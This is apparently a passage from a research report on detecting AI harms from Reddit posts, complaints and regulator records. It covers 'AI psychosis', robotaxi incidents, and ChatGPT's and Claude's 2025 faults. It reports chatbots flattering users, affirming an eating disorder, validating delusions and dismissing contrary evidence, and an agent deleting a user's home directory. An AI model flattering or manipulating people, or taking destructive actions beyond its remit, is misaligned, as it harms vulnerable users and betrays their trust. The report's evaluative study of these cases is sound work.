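| Technical glitches and outages | 80,345 | Bugs and crashes |
| Platform governance | 77,704 | Excessive content moderation |
| Privacy | 73,815 | Exposure of personal information |
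| Bias and unfairness | 70,157 | Treatment of gig workers |
| Financial harm | 65,094 | Job losses |
| Autonomous agents and devices | 50,670 | Faulty smart devices and robots |
| Misleading content | 45,170 | Deepfakes |
| Cybersecurity | 14,181 | Prompt injection and jailbreaks |
| Intellectual property | 9,157 | Imitation of artists |

The model built these categories from the posts, without a preset list. It extracted short phrases such as "API token leaks", merged similar ones and arranged the 20,000 most common into a hierarchy. Rowe and colleagues report 1.6 million phrases and an average of 4.89 per post, which fits about 327,000 posts, not 575,000. Their cost table lists a 12-month version of the dataset with almost exactly that many posts. If the model built the categories from those 12 months, a harm that emerged in the other six months may have no subcategory of its own.

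The researchers compared the Reddit categories with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which experts compiled from existing literature. The categories fully covered 13 of the repository's 24 types of risk, partly covered eight, and missed environmental harm, the concentration of power, and AI welfare. These gaps are to be expected, because people mostly post about what they notice in their own lives. Over 70% of the flagged posts concern harm to the person posting.

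The dataset has two serious gaps for matching harms to products. The model recorded six features of each post, including who was harmed and how severe the author thought the harm was, but not the name of the product. Researchers therefore have to identify the product from the subreddit, the date or a second reading of the text. The method also has no deduplication step, so the table counts posts rather than events.

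### Recalculating the filter's recall

Rowe and colleagues report a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.97 for the filter, based on two researchers' check of 50 posts it had flagged and 50 it had not. These scores imply that 35 of the flagged posts were relevant and that the filter missed one relevant post among the other 50, so recall in this sample was 35 ÷ 36.

However, half of the sample consisted of flagged posts, compared with only a tenth of the full collection. Each miss should therefore count about nine times as much. The following estimate is not in the paper, but it uses the paper's own figures:

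**relevant posts flagged = 574,761 × 70% ≈ 402,000**

**relevant posts missed = (5,754,505 − 574,761) × 2% ≈ 104,000**

**recall = 402,000 ÷ (402,000 + 104,000) ≈ 0.80**

The description of the method does not make clear whether the 5.7 million posts include those under 50 words. Apparently they do not, because the cost table lists 5,754,505 calls to the filter, and short posts would not have needed one. On that reading, about 5.2 million posts were left unflagged. The 0.80 does not cover shorter posts, some of which must also have described harms.

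The recall estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single miss. The 95% range for one miss in 50 unflagged posts is 0.05% to about 11%, which would put recall from 0.99 down to 0.42. Reading another thousand unflagged posts would narrow this range considerably.

If 30% of the posts the filter flagged are irrelevant, the dataset contains about 172,000 false matches. Rowe and colleagues expected the later sorting to remove them, but only 21,629 posts ended up under "Other", so most of the false matches are probably still in the 12 categories.

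### Spikes, steady growth and the claim of early detection

The clearest spikes are in posts from people grieving for an AI companion that a company had changed or withdrawn. The largest came in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and initially withdrew its predecessor, GPT-4o, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Smaller spikes followed Character.AI's restrictions on under-18s in October 2025 and its removal of older models in April and May 2026. More than half of the 8,477 posts came from r/CharacterAI, r/ChatGPTcomplaints and r/ChatGPT, so for these posts the subreddit often identifies the product.

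The share of posts in the dataset about exaggerated claims for AI grew steadily over the 18 months. Many came from employees whose managers had told them to use AI without understanding its limits. Posts about the privacy and security risks of agents rose steeply in early 2026, as OpenClaw and similar tools spread. One user described returning to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory.

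A growing share is better evidence than a growing count, because the dataset as a whole grew too. But the choice of subreddits could produce some of the growth. Rowe and colleagues picked the 1,000 subreddits where AI-harm posts made up the highest share of posts in May and June 2026. This method would leave out communities that were full of complaints in early 2025 but had since moved on to other topics, and include ones that had just begun to discuss agents. Comparing the trend with one from subreddits chosen using the first two months would show how much the selection affects the result.

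The researchers say their method cuts the time needed to detect harms "from months to days". Their main evidence is that the grief posts rose within days of the product changes. But OpenAI and Character.AI already knew when they had changed their products. The posts could help them see how badly some users had taken the changes, but did not uncover a hidden fault. The paper doesn't compare the dates of the posts with dates in any incident database or official record, so it doesn't measure any lead time.

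The analysis was also retrospective, since the researchers ran the model in August 2026. The category for grief over AI companions came from posts written during and after the August 2025 spike, so an analyst at the time would not have had that category to watch. A fair test would fix the method on a set date, run it on new posts every week, and count false alarms as well as successes.

### Posts about delusions

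Chatbot-linked delusions are a harder test because no company announced them. People use the term "AI psychosis" for psychotic symptoms that begin or get worse during intensive chatbot use. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that the term is not a recognised diagnosis and that most reported cases involve delusions, often grandiose, without hallucinations.

The best-known post is a thread on r/ChatGPT called "Chatgpt induced psychosis". A 27-year-old teacher wrote that her partner believed ChatGPT was giving him the answers to the universe. Mind Matters quotes a Rolling Stone article of 4 May 2025 that describes the thread as circulating that week and its replies as full of similar stories. Rowe and colleagues left comments out of their dataset, so their method would have counted the whole thread as one post.

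Their filter would also tend to miss posts by people who are currently deluded, because it selects descriptions of harm. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reports that moderators of r/accelerate banned more than 100 people who believed they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. Someone who believes this is more likely to post it as good news than as a complaint.

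Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* takes a more direct approach, searching hundreds or possibly thousands of Reddit accounts for users who said they had "awakened" an AI persona. Lopez recorded 115 cases, dated the start of the typical case to early or mid-April 2025, and guessed that the true number was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. Lopez doubts that "psychosis" is the right word for most of these people, so even an accurate count would not show how many were ill.

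In Rowe and colleagues' dataset, the subcategory that includes delusions has 5,393 posts, but it also covers suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Other Reddit studies are no better for estimating how common delusions are. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction. Dependency made up about 15% of posts, and mental-health harms and harmful outputs about 5%, but dependency would rank high because one of the two subreddits is about chatbot addiction. *AI Psychosis* (2026) uses Reddit data to test whether chatbots amplify delusion-related language, but the posts date from April 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so they are not reports of harm from it.

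### What 185 people reported to a support group

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that people sent to the Human Line Project, a support group. Users wrote 95, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Raters with clinical experience found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 reports. In 50 of these, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. ChatGPT was involved in 68% of all 185 reports, which may simply reflect its popularity.

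The reports support the idea that people with delusions often don't recognise them. Loss of insight appeared 38 percentage points more often in reports from other people than in reports from users. A sensor that relies on users' own complaints would therefore miss many of the worst cases, although relatives may also be more likely to report severe ones.

These reports contain more detail than most posts, but nobody verified them. Before resolving their disagreements, the raters agreed on whether delusions were present in only 71% of cases, giving a kappa of 0.52. The form for relatives and friends listed psychosis and delusions among the harms to tick, and included questions on whether the person had become isolated and whether they had described the AI as conscious or alive. These prompts make answers easier to compare, but they probably also lead more people to mention each problem.

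Most of the 86 reports that dated the start of the harm placed it between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that this could reflect growing use of chatbots, but also that OpenAI admitted an April update had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. The survey's timing may also explain the pattern. It opened on 7 August 2025, two weeks before The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that stories of "AI psychosis" had gone viral. People with a recent episode were probably more likely to find the form and to remember when their problems started.

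### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, received a complaint about ChatGPT and delusions before the Reddit thread became well known. In March 2025, a woman in Utah reported that ChatGPT was advising her son not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She believed ChatGPT was making his delusions worse, and she could not find a phone number for OpenAI.

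Gizmodo published this complaint and several others in *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* after a freedom-of-information request. The FTC had received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in about a year, including some about subscriptions and one about a sick puppy. Two from April also describe people losing touch with reality. In one, a user in Virginia had stayed awake for more than 24 hours, believing that assassins were after them. In the other, a user in Washington state said that ChatGPT had affirmed their view of reality for most of an hour and then retracted what it had said.

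The complaints count as official records here because the FTC is a public body, but they are still unverified accounts. Gizmodo could not check them because the FTC had removed the names. Parts of the Washington complaint also read as if a chatbot had written them, such as its description of itself as "admissible testimony from within the system itself". An investigator would need the original conversation to separate what happened from what ChatGPT later said about it.

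### Estimating the lead time

The Senate held a hearing on chatbot harms in September 2025, and state attorneys general warned large technology companies about "delusional" outputs that December, according to the reference list of *DelusionEval* (2026). In October 2025, OpenAI published its own estimates of users in crisis. The table compares each date with that of the Reddit thread, which appeared no later than 4 May.

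| Date | Event | Timing relative to the thread |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The FTC receives the Utah complaint | About a month or more earlier |
| 4 May 2025 | Rolling Stone publishes its article | Probably within days |
| 20 May 2025 | The OECD's monitor dates its entry | Two to three weeks later |
| August 2025 or later | Gizmodo publishes the FTC complaints | At least three months later |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI publishes its estimates | Almost six months later |
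| 10 December 2025 | Reuters reports the attorneys general's warning | About seven months later |

The public could read the thread about three months before the FTC complaints and almost six months before OpenAI's figures, but it was barely ahead of press coverage. The FTC itself had already received the Utah complaint when the thread appeared. One complaint is hardly a pattern, but by the end of April the agency had at least three that described delusions or something close to them. The thread's main advantage was that other people could read it and add their own stories.

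The OECD entry *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns* (2025) draws on Reddit testimonies and the Rolling Stone article, so it provides no extra confirmation.

These dates show only when well-known reports appeared, not when a sensor would have raised an alarm. There were probably earlier posts, and individual cases go back further. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who talked to the companion chatbot Replika about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. After his arrest in 2021, an assessment under the Mental Health Act found that he was suffering from psychosis, so an official record of one case existed years before anyone spoke of a wave.

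Rowe and colleagues' dataset could give a better estimate because it begins four months before the thread. Someone could take its posts about severe mental-health crises, pick out those about delusions, and plot them by week to see whether their number rose before May 2025.

### OpenAI's estimates and the lawsuits

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

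These numbers are far larger than any collection of posts would suggest. The crisis subcategory on Reddit averages about 69 posts a week. But dividing the number of posts by OpenAI's figures would not give the reporting propensity, because OpenAI counted people who showed signs of illness, whether or not ChatGPT had harmed them. Some were probably ill already and might have received good advice.

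Mengesha and colleagues used the 0.15% figure to estimate how often chatbots responded badly to US users seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that users had 4 million conversations seeking this support in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number with a harmful response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60% to about a third. They classed the trend as "mitigating" because total harm grew while the average conversation became safer.

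The estimate rests on strong assumptions, though. It applies OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and its rates of bad responses come from conversations that OpenAI had classed as challenging. The rates were probably lower in ordinary conversations. A harmful response also may not injure anyone, and the calculation covers self-harm, not delusions.

Lawsuits can provide evidence that posts lack, because a court can order a company to hand over complete conversation logs. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* describes the suit that Adam Raine's parents filed against OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son over several months before his suicide. That case is not about delusions. Mengesha and colleagues also cite a January 2026 report that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle suits over teenagers' mental health and suicides.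 A settlement normally leaves undecided whether the product caused the harm.

### What would show that a chatbot caused the illness

Some ChatGPT users would develop psychosis even if the chatbot had no effect. If 30 in every 100,000 people have a first episode each year and ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are at average risk, about 240,000 of them would have a first episode in a year. Many would have used ChatGPT shortly beforehand, and some would have discussed their delusions with it. Their families could then find alarming conversations and reasonably suspect ChatGPT, although the illness would have occurred anyway.

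The illness may also come first. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* considers it equally plausible that existing vulnerability leads people to use chatbots heavily, which then worsens their condition. Someone in the early stages of mania may sleep very little and want to talk all night, and a chatbot is always available.

Individual cases often have several possible causes. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) describes a 30-year-old with no previous psychiatric incidents who sent more than 1,400 messages in 48 hours but was also severely sleep-deprived. Another man had slept very little, was taking hormones and had previously had a drug-induced psychosis. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) cites 17 possible cases from media reports and warns that no one had clinically validated them.

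Conversation logs are better evidence of what the chatbot contributed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a chatbot that claimed to be sentient. When a user showed it contradicting articles and accounts from people they knew, the chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger. A log like this is strong evidence that a chatbot reinforced a false belief, but it can't show whether the person would have become ill without the chatbot.

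Reinforcing a delusion may still be enough to count as an AI incident, which only requires that the system contributed to harm. In the Utah case, a doctor could check whether the son stopped taking his medication after ChatGPT advised him to, and whether he then got worse. That would be much easier to establish than whether ChatGPT caused his delusions.

A psychiatrist assessing a case would want a diagnosis, a dated history from the patient and their family, drug tests, sleep records and the full chat logs. The most useful detail is whether the first symptoms came before or after the intensive chatbot use. Improvement after the person stops using the chatbot would suggest that the chatbot contributed, but patients often start medication and sleeping properly at the same time. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* is a rare case report that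 includes the conversations. The patient had used the chatbot to make sense of a psychedelic experience, and the title attributes his psychosis to the substance.

Cause is easier to establish when there is a physical link, such as a substance that a laboratory can measure in the blood, than when the suspected cause is a chatbot's flattery. Gizmodo describes a 60-year-old man who developed psychosis from bromide poisoning after ChatGPT reportedly told him he could safely take bromide to cut down on table salt.

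To find out whether chatbots increase the risk in general, researchers would have to compare groups. They could check whether people with a first episode of psychosis had used chatbots more than similar people without one, counting only use from well before the first symptoms. They could also follow healthy users over time, but they would need a very large group. At 30 cases per 100,000 people a year, about three cases would be expected each year among 10,000 heavy users. If heavy use doubled the risk, there would be six, a difference that could easily be chance. Among a million users, the same doubling would raise the number from 300 to 600, which is far less likely to be chance.

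Research on AI psychosis was still limited. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on the subject, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated users.

AI companies could run the strongest test themselves. When releasing a model less likely to validate delusions, a company could first give it to a random half of its users. The two halves should then be similar in their sleep, drug use and previous illness, so a lasting difference in rates of psychosis would suggest that the model caused it. The company would need medical records from users who had agreed to share them. Signs in the conversations wouldn't be enough, because people may confide less in a chatbot that disagrees with them.

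## Driverless cars: public reports compared with California's collision records

Driverless cars are the AI product most like the highways in the Harvey study. A witness can often tell from the car which company runs it, and knows the street and the time. Companies must also report crashes to regulators, so there is usually an official record to check a post against.

"Tesla" is still ambiguous because it could mean a robotaxi or a private car with driver assistance. A lexicon would have to require a confirming word such as "robotaxi", as with "45" in Houston. A bystander also can't see which software version a car is running.

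### Comparing news reports with collision reports

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the monthly number of autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database with the number of collisions that companies had reported to the California DMV since January 2019. The database sample contains 75 incidents, dated July 2014 to February 2025. Because the database relies mainly on news, the comparison tests news reports rather than social media posts.

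The monthly counts were very weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Shifting one series against the other by up to six months raised the correlation to at most 0.199, with the news two months behind, and even that was not statistically significant.

The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, based on how the count compared with its average and whether it was rising. The phases include "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated", in which harm continues but controls contain it. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance (a kappa of only 0.062).

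The phase comparison somewhat understates how well the news tracked the DMV records. In 54% of the months, the database had no incident, so those months automatically fell into the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. The DMV series had no months in that phase, so they could not match. By the paper's percentages, the phases matched in about 13 of the remaining 39 months, compared with about eight expected by chance. These figures use the paper's total of 85 months, although the period from January 2019 to February 2025 has only 74.

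Sparse coverage also limits how high the correlation could have been. Suppose California averaged ten collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and journalists covered a random 6% of them. The correlation between the two monthly counts would be only about 0.37. The 95% range for the observed correlation of 0.123 extends to about 0.34, so sparse coverage could explain much of the poor match. Under the same assumptions, if public posts captured a random half of all collisions, the correlation would be about 0.85. Nobody has shown that posts cover close to half, but the calculation is a reason not to assume that they would match the records as poorly as the news did.

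The two series also count different things. The DMV counts every reported collision in California, however minor. The database includes incidents from outside the state and some that weren't collisions, such as allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Matching individual events would be a better test. Researchers could look for a DMV report on each Californian collision in the database, then check how many of the DMV's injury crashes the database missed.

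However, the number of incidents in the news did not fall when a large fleet left the road. Cruise, a competitor of Waymo, suspended its driverless cars in October 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian, and its collisions in the DMV reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The database had slightly more incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The increase was not statistically significant, and Abraham and colleagues attribute it to a surge in coverage.

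### Correcting for delay, exposure and media attention

Abraham and colleagues propose three corrections that could apply equally well to posts.

The first is for delay. Some recent incidents have not yet reached the news, so the latest months look safer than they were:

**corrected count = incidents reported so far ÷ share expected to have been reported by now**

The delay averaged 170 days, in large part because a few reports were very late. The curve fitted to the delays has a median of about 17 days and implies that 59% of reports appear within 30 days. If the database has three incidents from a month ago, dividing by 59% gives a corrected count of about five. The correction can't help when a month has no reports, because the result is still zero.

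The second correction is for exposure, which for cars means dividing the number of incidents by miles driven. Suppose a fleet has two incidents in 500,000 miles one month and six in 3 million miles a year later. The count has tripled, but the rate has halved, from four incidents per million miles to two.

For December 2020 to November 2024, the researchers divided 39 incidents by 23.4 million autonomous miles driven in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The number of incidents stayed roughly flat while the rate per mile fell. They take this as a sign that the incidents resulted from growing use rather than growing danger. However, the fall in the rate could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The incidents also came from several places while the miles came only from California, so the rate is too high for California and doesn't describe anywhere else.

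The third correction is for media attention. It estimates how much reported incidents tend to rise when more people search for the topic on Google, and removes that rise. The researchers applied this to deepfakes, where a rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents. On that estimate, if a month with normal attention would have 10 incidents, a month with that much extra attention should have about 19, and only incidents beyond 19 would suggest that the risk had grown. The 88% estimate is uncertain (p = 0.12).

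This correction can also remove a real increase in harm. People search for a topic when something bad has happened, so a wave of real incidents would raise both searches and reports. The researchers did not apply it to driverless cars, arguing that surges in coverage are short and don't systematically bias reporting. That argument is hard to reconcile with their explanation of the Cruise figures.

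### What informed readers found in the same incidents

Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know the industry can extract more information from the database than a statistical model can. They read the incident reports without using the DMV data and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in February 2016, the growth of Cruise's service (which they date from an incident in June 2022), and Cruise's exit after October 2023.

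A statistical search for sudden shifts in the DMV series had found five, in April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024. The researchers think their reading identified two of the most important. These are presumably December 2021 and August 2023, which came six and two months, respectively, before the nearest turning points from the reading. The 2016 incident came before the DMV series began, and the reading missed the other three shifts.

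This is weak evidence for expert panels. The readers were the researchers, who already knew that Cruise had expanded and then stopped. Anyone who followed the industry could have named both events without the database. The researchers also chose which incidents mattered, and no rule prevented them from choosing others. A fairer test would ask experts who hadn't seen the DMV data to date any shifts using the incident reports, and would count wrong dates as well as right ones. It would work best for a city or period whose history the experts didn't know.

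The researchers excluded Tesla incidents because reading about them showed that a human had been supervising the car in each one. Monthly counts don't include that information.

### Videos that came before the official record

In several cases, a public video or a company's own report can be dated against what the regulator did:

| Episode | Public video | Regulator or recall | Federal crash report |
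|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's robotaxi launch, Austin | From 22 June 2025 | NHTSA contacted Tesla on 23 June | None due for the reported driving errors, which were not crashes |
| Waymo passing a school bus, Atlanta | Recorded 22 September 2025 | NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October | None due, as there was no crash |
| Waymo hitting a child, Santa Monica | None cited | NHTSA opened an investigation in January 2026 | 28 January 2026, five days after the crash |
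| Waymo entering a flooded road | None cited | Waymo filed a recall report on 6 May 2026, 16 days after the event | None cited |

Tesla started its paid service in Austin with about a dozen cars. Riders posted videos the same day, and CBS News describes one in which a car entered a left-turn lane and then went straight. Other videos appeared to show speeding and sudden braking. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), NHTSA contacted Tesla a day after the launch. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the agency had reviewed videos online first.

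This is the clearest case of posts prompting a regulator to act, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Only a few cars were running, all in one city, and the riders had come to a launch event and were filming. They must have been far more likely to report a problem than riders would be on an ordinary taxi ride a year later. A drop in the number of videos after the first week would therefore be weak evidence that the cars had improved.

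The public also learned little about what caused the errors. On 1 July, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with further questions, and it published the letter on 7 August. Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reports that Tesla had asked for its response to be kept confidential and that no public version was available.

A woman passing by filmed a Waymo car driving around a school bus that was letting children off, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Car Illegally Passes Stopped School Bus in Atlanta*. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the local station WXIA-TV aired video of a Waymo doing this in September. NHTSA opened its investigation 25 days after the incident. The document opening the investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025), lists "Media Reports" as the prompt, so the video seems to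 have reached the agency through journalists, though it may also have spread on social media.

NHTSA knew of only one incident and no crashes, but because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, it reasoned that similar incidents had very probably happened before. This is a sensible way to use a single well-documented post. One video can't provide a rate, but a large fleet will probably have repeated a fault that doesn't depend on something peculiar to one street.

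The Atlanta incident led Austin's school district to review footage from its bus cameras. It found that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 20 times since August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Its bus drivers hadn't reported any of these passes, and a sensor that relied on complaints from people in Austin could have missed all 20.

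The cameras also allow a comparison with human drivers. School Transportation News reports that the district has cameras on all 519 of its buses and records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or about 190 a week if a school year has 36 weeks. Waymo's cars averaged 1.5 a week, according to the district's letter to the company, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025). Waymo therefore accounted for less than 1% of illegal passes, but that could still be high if its cars made up a smaller share of the traffic that met a stopped bus. NHTSA later asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, a count needed to compare its rate of illegal passes with that of human drivers.

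Waymo may have known about the problem as early as the public did. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, the day of the Atlanta video, and says it found the event through "field monitoring". The report doesn't name the city, so it's unclear whether this is the same incident. Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August, updated its cars between 5 and 17 November, and filed the recall report on 10 December, 79 days after the video.

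The school districts' records cast doubt on that explanation. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026), and that release can't have caused any that happened before 20 August. Austin's district reported in its letter that five violations occurred after Waymo assured it on 5 November that the update was in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but violations continued in January. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked, and Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after November 2025. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, but violations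 can occur without a citation.

In both the Tesla and the Waymo case, the videos were useful because they showed dangerous driving that the federal crash-reporting system doesn't record. No crash report was due in either case, so the posts or news videos had no lead time over one.

### Cases in 2026 where the company reported first

NHTSA records that Waymo told the agency on 23 January 2026 that one of its cars had struck a child near an elementary school earlier that day. A bystander's post could have appeared only a few hours before that notice, at most. The formal crash report followed on 28 January.

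Two later recalls also seem to have started inside Waymo. On 20 April 2026, an empty car drove into a flooded stretch of road, and that same day Waymo restricted where its cars could go, according to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The other recall followed 13 events in which cars drove into freeway construction zones, six in Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) was filed on 2 July, 82 days after the first event, but Waymo's safety committee had begun reviewing the Phoenix events on 20 April. If another driver had posted about the first event on the day it happened, 11 April, the public could have known almost three months before the filing, but Waymo could have started its review at most nine days earlier.

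Neither recall report mentions public posts. Posts may still have played a part, since Waymo wrote both reports and decided what to include. But Waymo can monitor its whole fleet, so it needs strangers' videos less than a regulator or a school district does.

Incident summaries can also confuse the order of events. In September 2026, NHTSA began an audit of Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, a day after the company started offering rides. ABC7 New York's *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026) describes the audit as a check on whether the cars comply with federal rules. In November, the OECD's monitor added an AI-written entry about the broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson, whose Cybercab had reportedly run red lights. According to the entry, the malfunctions "prompted federal safety investigations". If this refers to the September audit, the investigation began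 two months before the entry appeared. Anyone calculating lead times from such summaries could credit a video with an investigation that it didn't cause.

### What the crash reports leave out

Tesla's robotaxi crashes show how little a public crash report may contain. The company reported three crashes from July 2025 but withheld the details, according to Electrek's *Tesla is trying to hide 3 Robotaxi accidents*. By February 2026 it had reported 14, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Until May 2026, every narrative contained only the same statement that it might contain confidential business information. Electrek reports that Tesla, the only operator of automated vehicles to redact all of its narratives, then released all 17.

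Without the narratives, people could count the crashes but not interpret them. TechSpot divided four reported crashes by the roughly 250,000 miles that Tesla had announced to investors and got about one crash every 62,500 miles. That is 16 per million miles, but with only four crashes the 95% confidence interval is about 4 to 41. The rate also includes crashes that the Tesla didn't cause. In one July 2025 report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the car was waiting at a red light when an SUV crept forward and hit it from behind. EVwire gives an average speed of 5.9 mph across the 17 reports, and several of the cars were stationary. The launch videos had shown cars choosing the wrong lane and speeding, a different problem that can't be confirmed or ruled out from these crash reports.

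The narratives also showed that a remote operator was driving the car in at least two of the crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Someone filming from the pavement would naturally have blamed the software.

A Waymo case from Austin shows the same problem without a crash. The National Transportation Safety Board describes it in the preliminary findings of *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A video of the scene would have identified the company correctly but could not have revealed the assistant's mistake.

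Crash reports can also arrive months late. In a September 2025 letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it was auditing the company's compliance because many of Tesla's reports were about crashes that had happened several months earlier or more. The letter covers Tesla's crash reports in general, not just those on robotaxis. With delays like these, a post could appear months before the official record, even though the rules require companies to report within days.

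NHTSA can demand much more information than it publishes. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo for the exact time, GPS coordinates and software version of every school-bus incident, and for video starting at least 30 seconds before each possible violation. It also asked how Waymo first learned of each incident. The answers would show how many incidents Waymo found itself and how many it learned about from other people.

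## Product faults that users noticed first: ChatGPT, Claude and Grok

Robotaxi companies must report collisions, but chatbot makers have no similar duty to report ordinary faults. When a chatbot gets worse, the most detailed official record is usually the explanation its maker publishes afterwards, as it was when ChatGPT began flattering its users in April 2025 and when Claude's answers deteriorated that August. Grok was an exception because it posted its sexualised edits of real people's photos on X, around New Year 2026, where anyone could see and count them.

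| | ChatGPT's flattery | Claude's worse answers | Grok's sexualised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault begins | 24 April 2025 | 5 August 2025 | December 2025, with a surge from 31 December |
| Public complaints | Within days | Widespread by late August | By 2 January 2026 at the latest |
| Company's first response | Changes ChatGPT's instructions on 27 April and explains on 29 April | Opens an incident in early September | Elon Musk warns users on 3 January not to make illegal content |
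| Formal account | 29 April and 2 May | 17 September | X announces restrictions on 14 January |
| Outside confirmation | Users' and journalists' tests before the update was gone | Users' examples, but no outside measurement of scale | Image samples published on 5 and 22 January |

Many of the complaints about Claude probably don't describe AI incidents, since a bad answer may harm nobody. They are still a useful test of public posts as a sensor because Anthropic later published what had gone wrong and when.

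### ChatGPT: an update that test users liked

OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

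OpenAI's tests had largely missed the model's flattery. The model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model because the other results were good.

Users' ratings may have helped cause the flattery as well as hide it. The update added a training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. People may rate a flattering reply highly because they enjoy it, so ratings of single replies are a poor way to detect flattery. Posts were probably more informative because users could compare examples and see that ChatGPT was praising everyone.

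In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test that Bloomberg had reported. A user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and it supplied them. The test was not an AI incident, but it is better evidence of the fault than a general complaint because other people could try the same prompt.

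The posts are much weaker evidence of how many people disliked the update. Users who enjoyed the praise had little reason to complain, and the advance testers had apparently preferred the new version.

OpenAI says it was clear by Sunday 27 April that the update was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Public posts could therefore have preceded the first fix by at most three days. OpenAI says it was watching "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", but it does not say how much of this came from social media.

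OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company thanked people who had spoken up and said the update had relied too much on short-term feedback. The developer and blogger Willison (2025) called the explanation "relatively thin" and said several journalists had already contacted him about the problem. OpenAI's fuller account of 2 May added the favourable test results and the expert testers' doubts, neither of which anyone could have learned from users' posts. By then ChatGPT was running the old version again, so outsiders could no longer test the faulty one there.

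### Claude: three bugs and contradictory complaints

The complaints about Claude in August and September 2025 had at least three causes. Learn Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's account, describes them:

| Bug | Symptoms | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished releasing the fix on 18 September |
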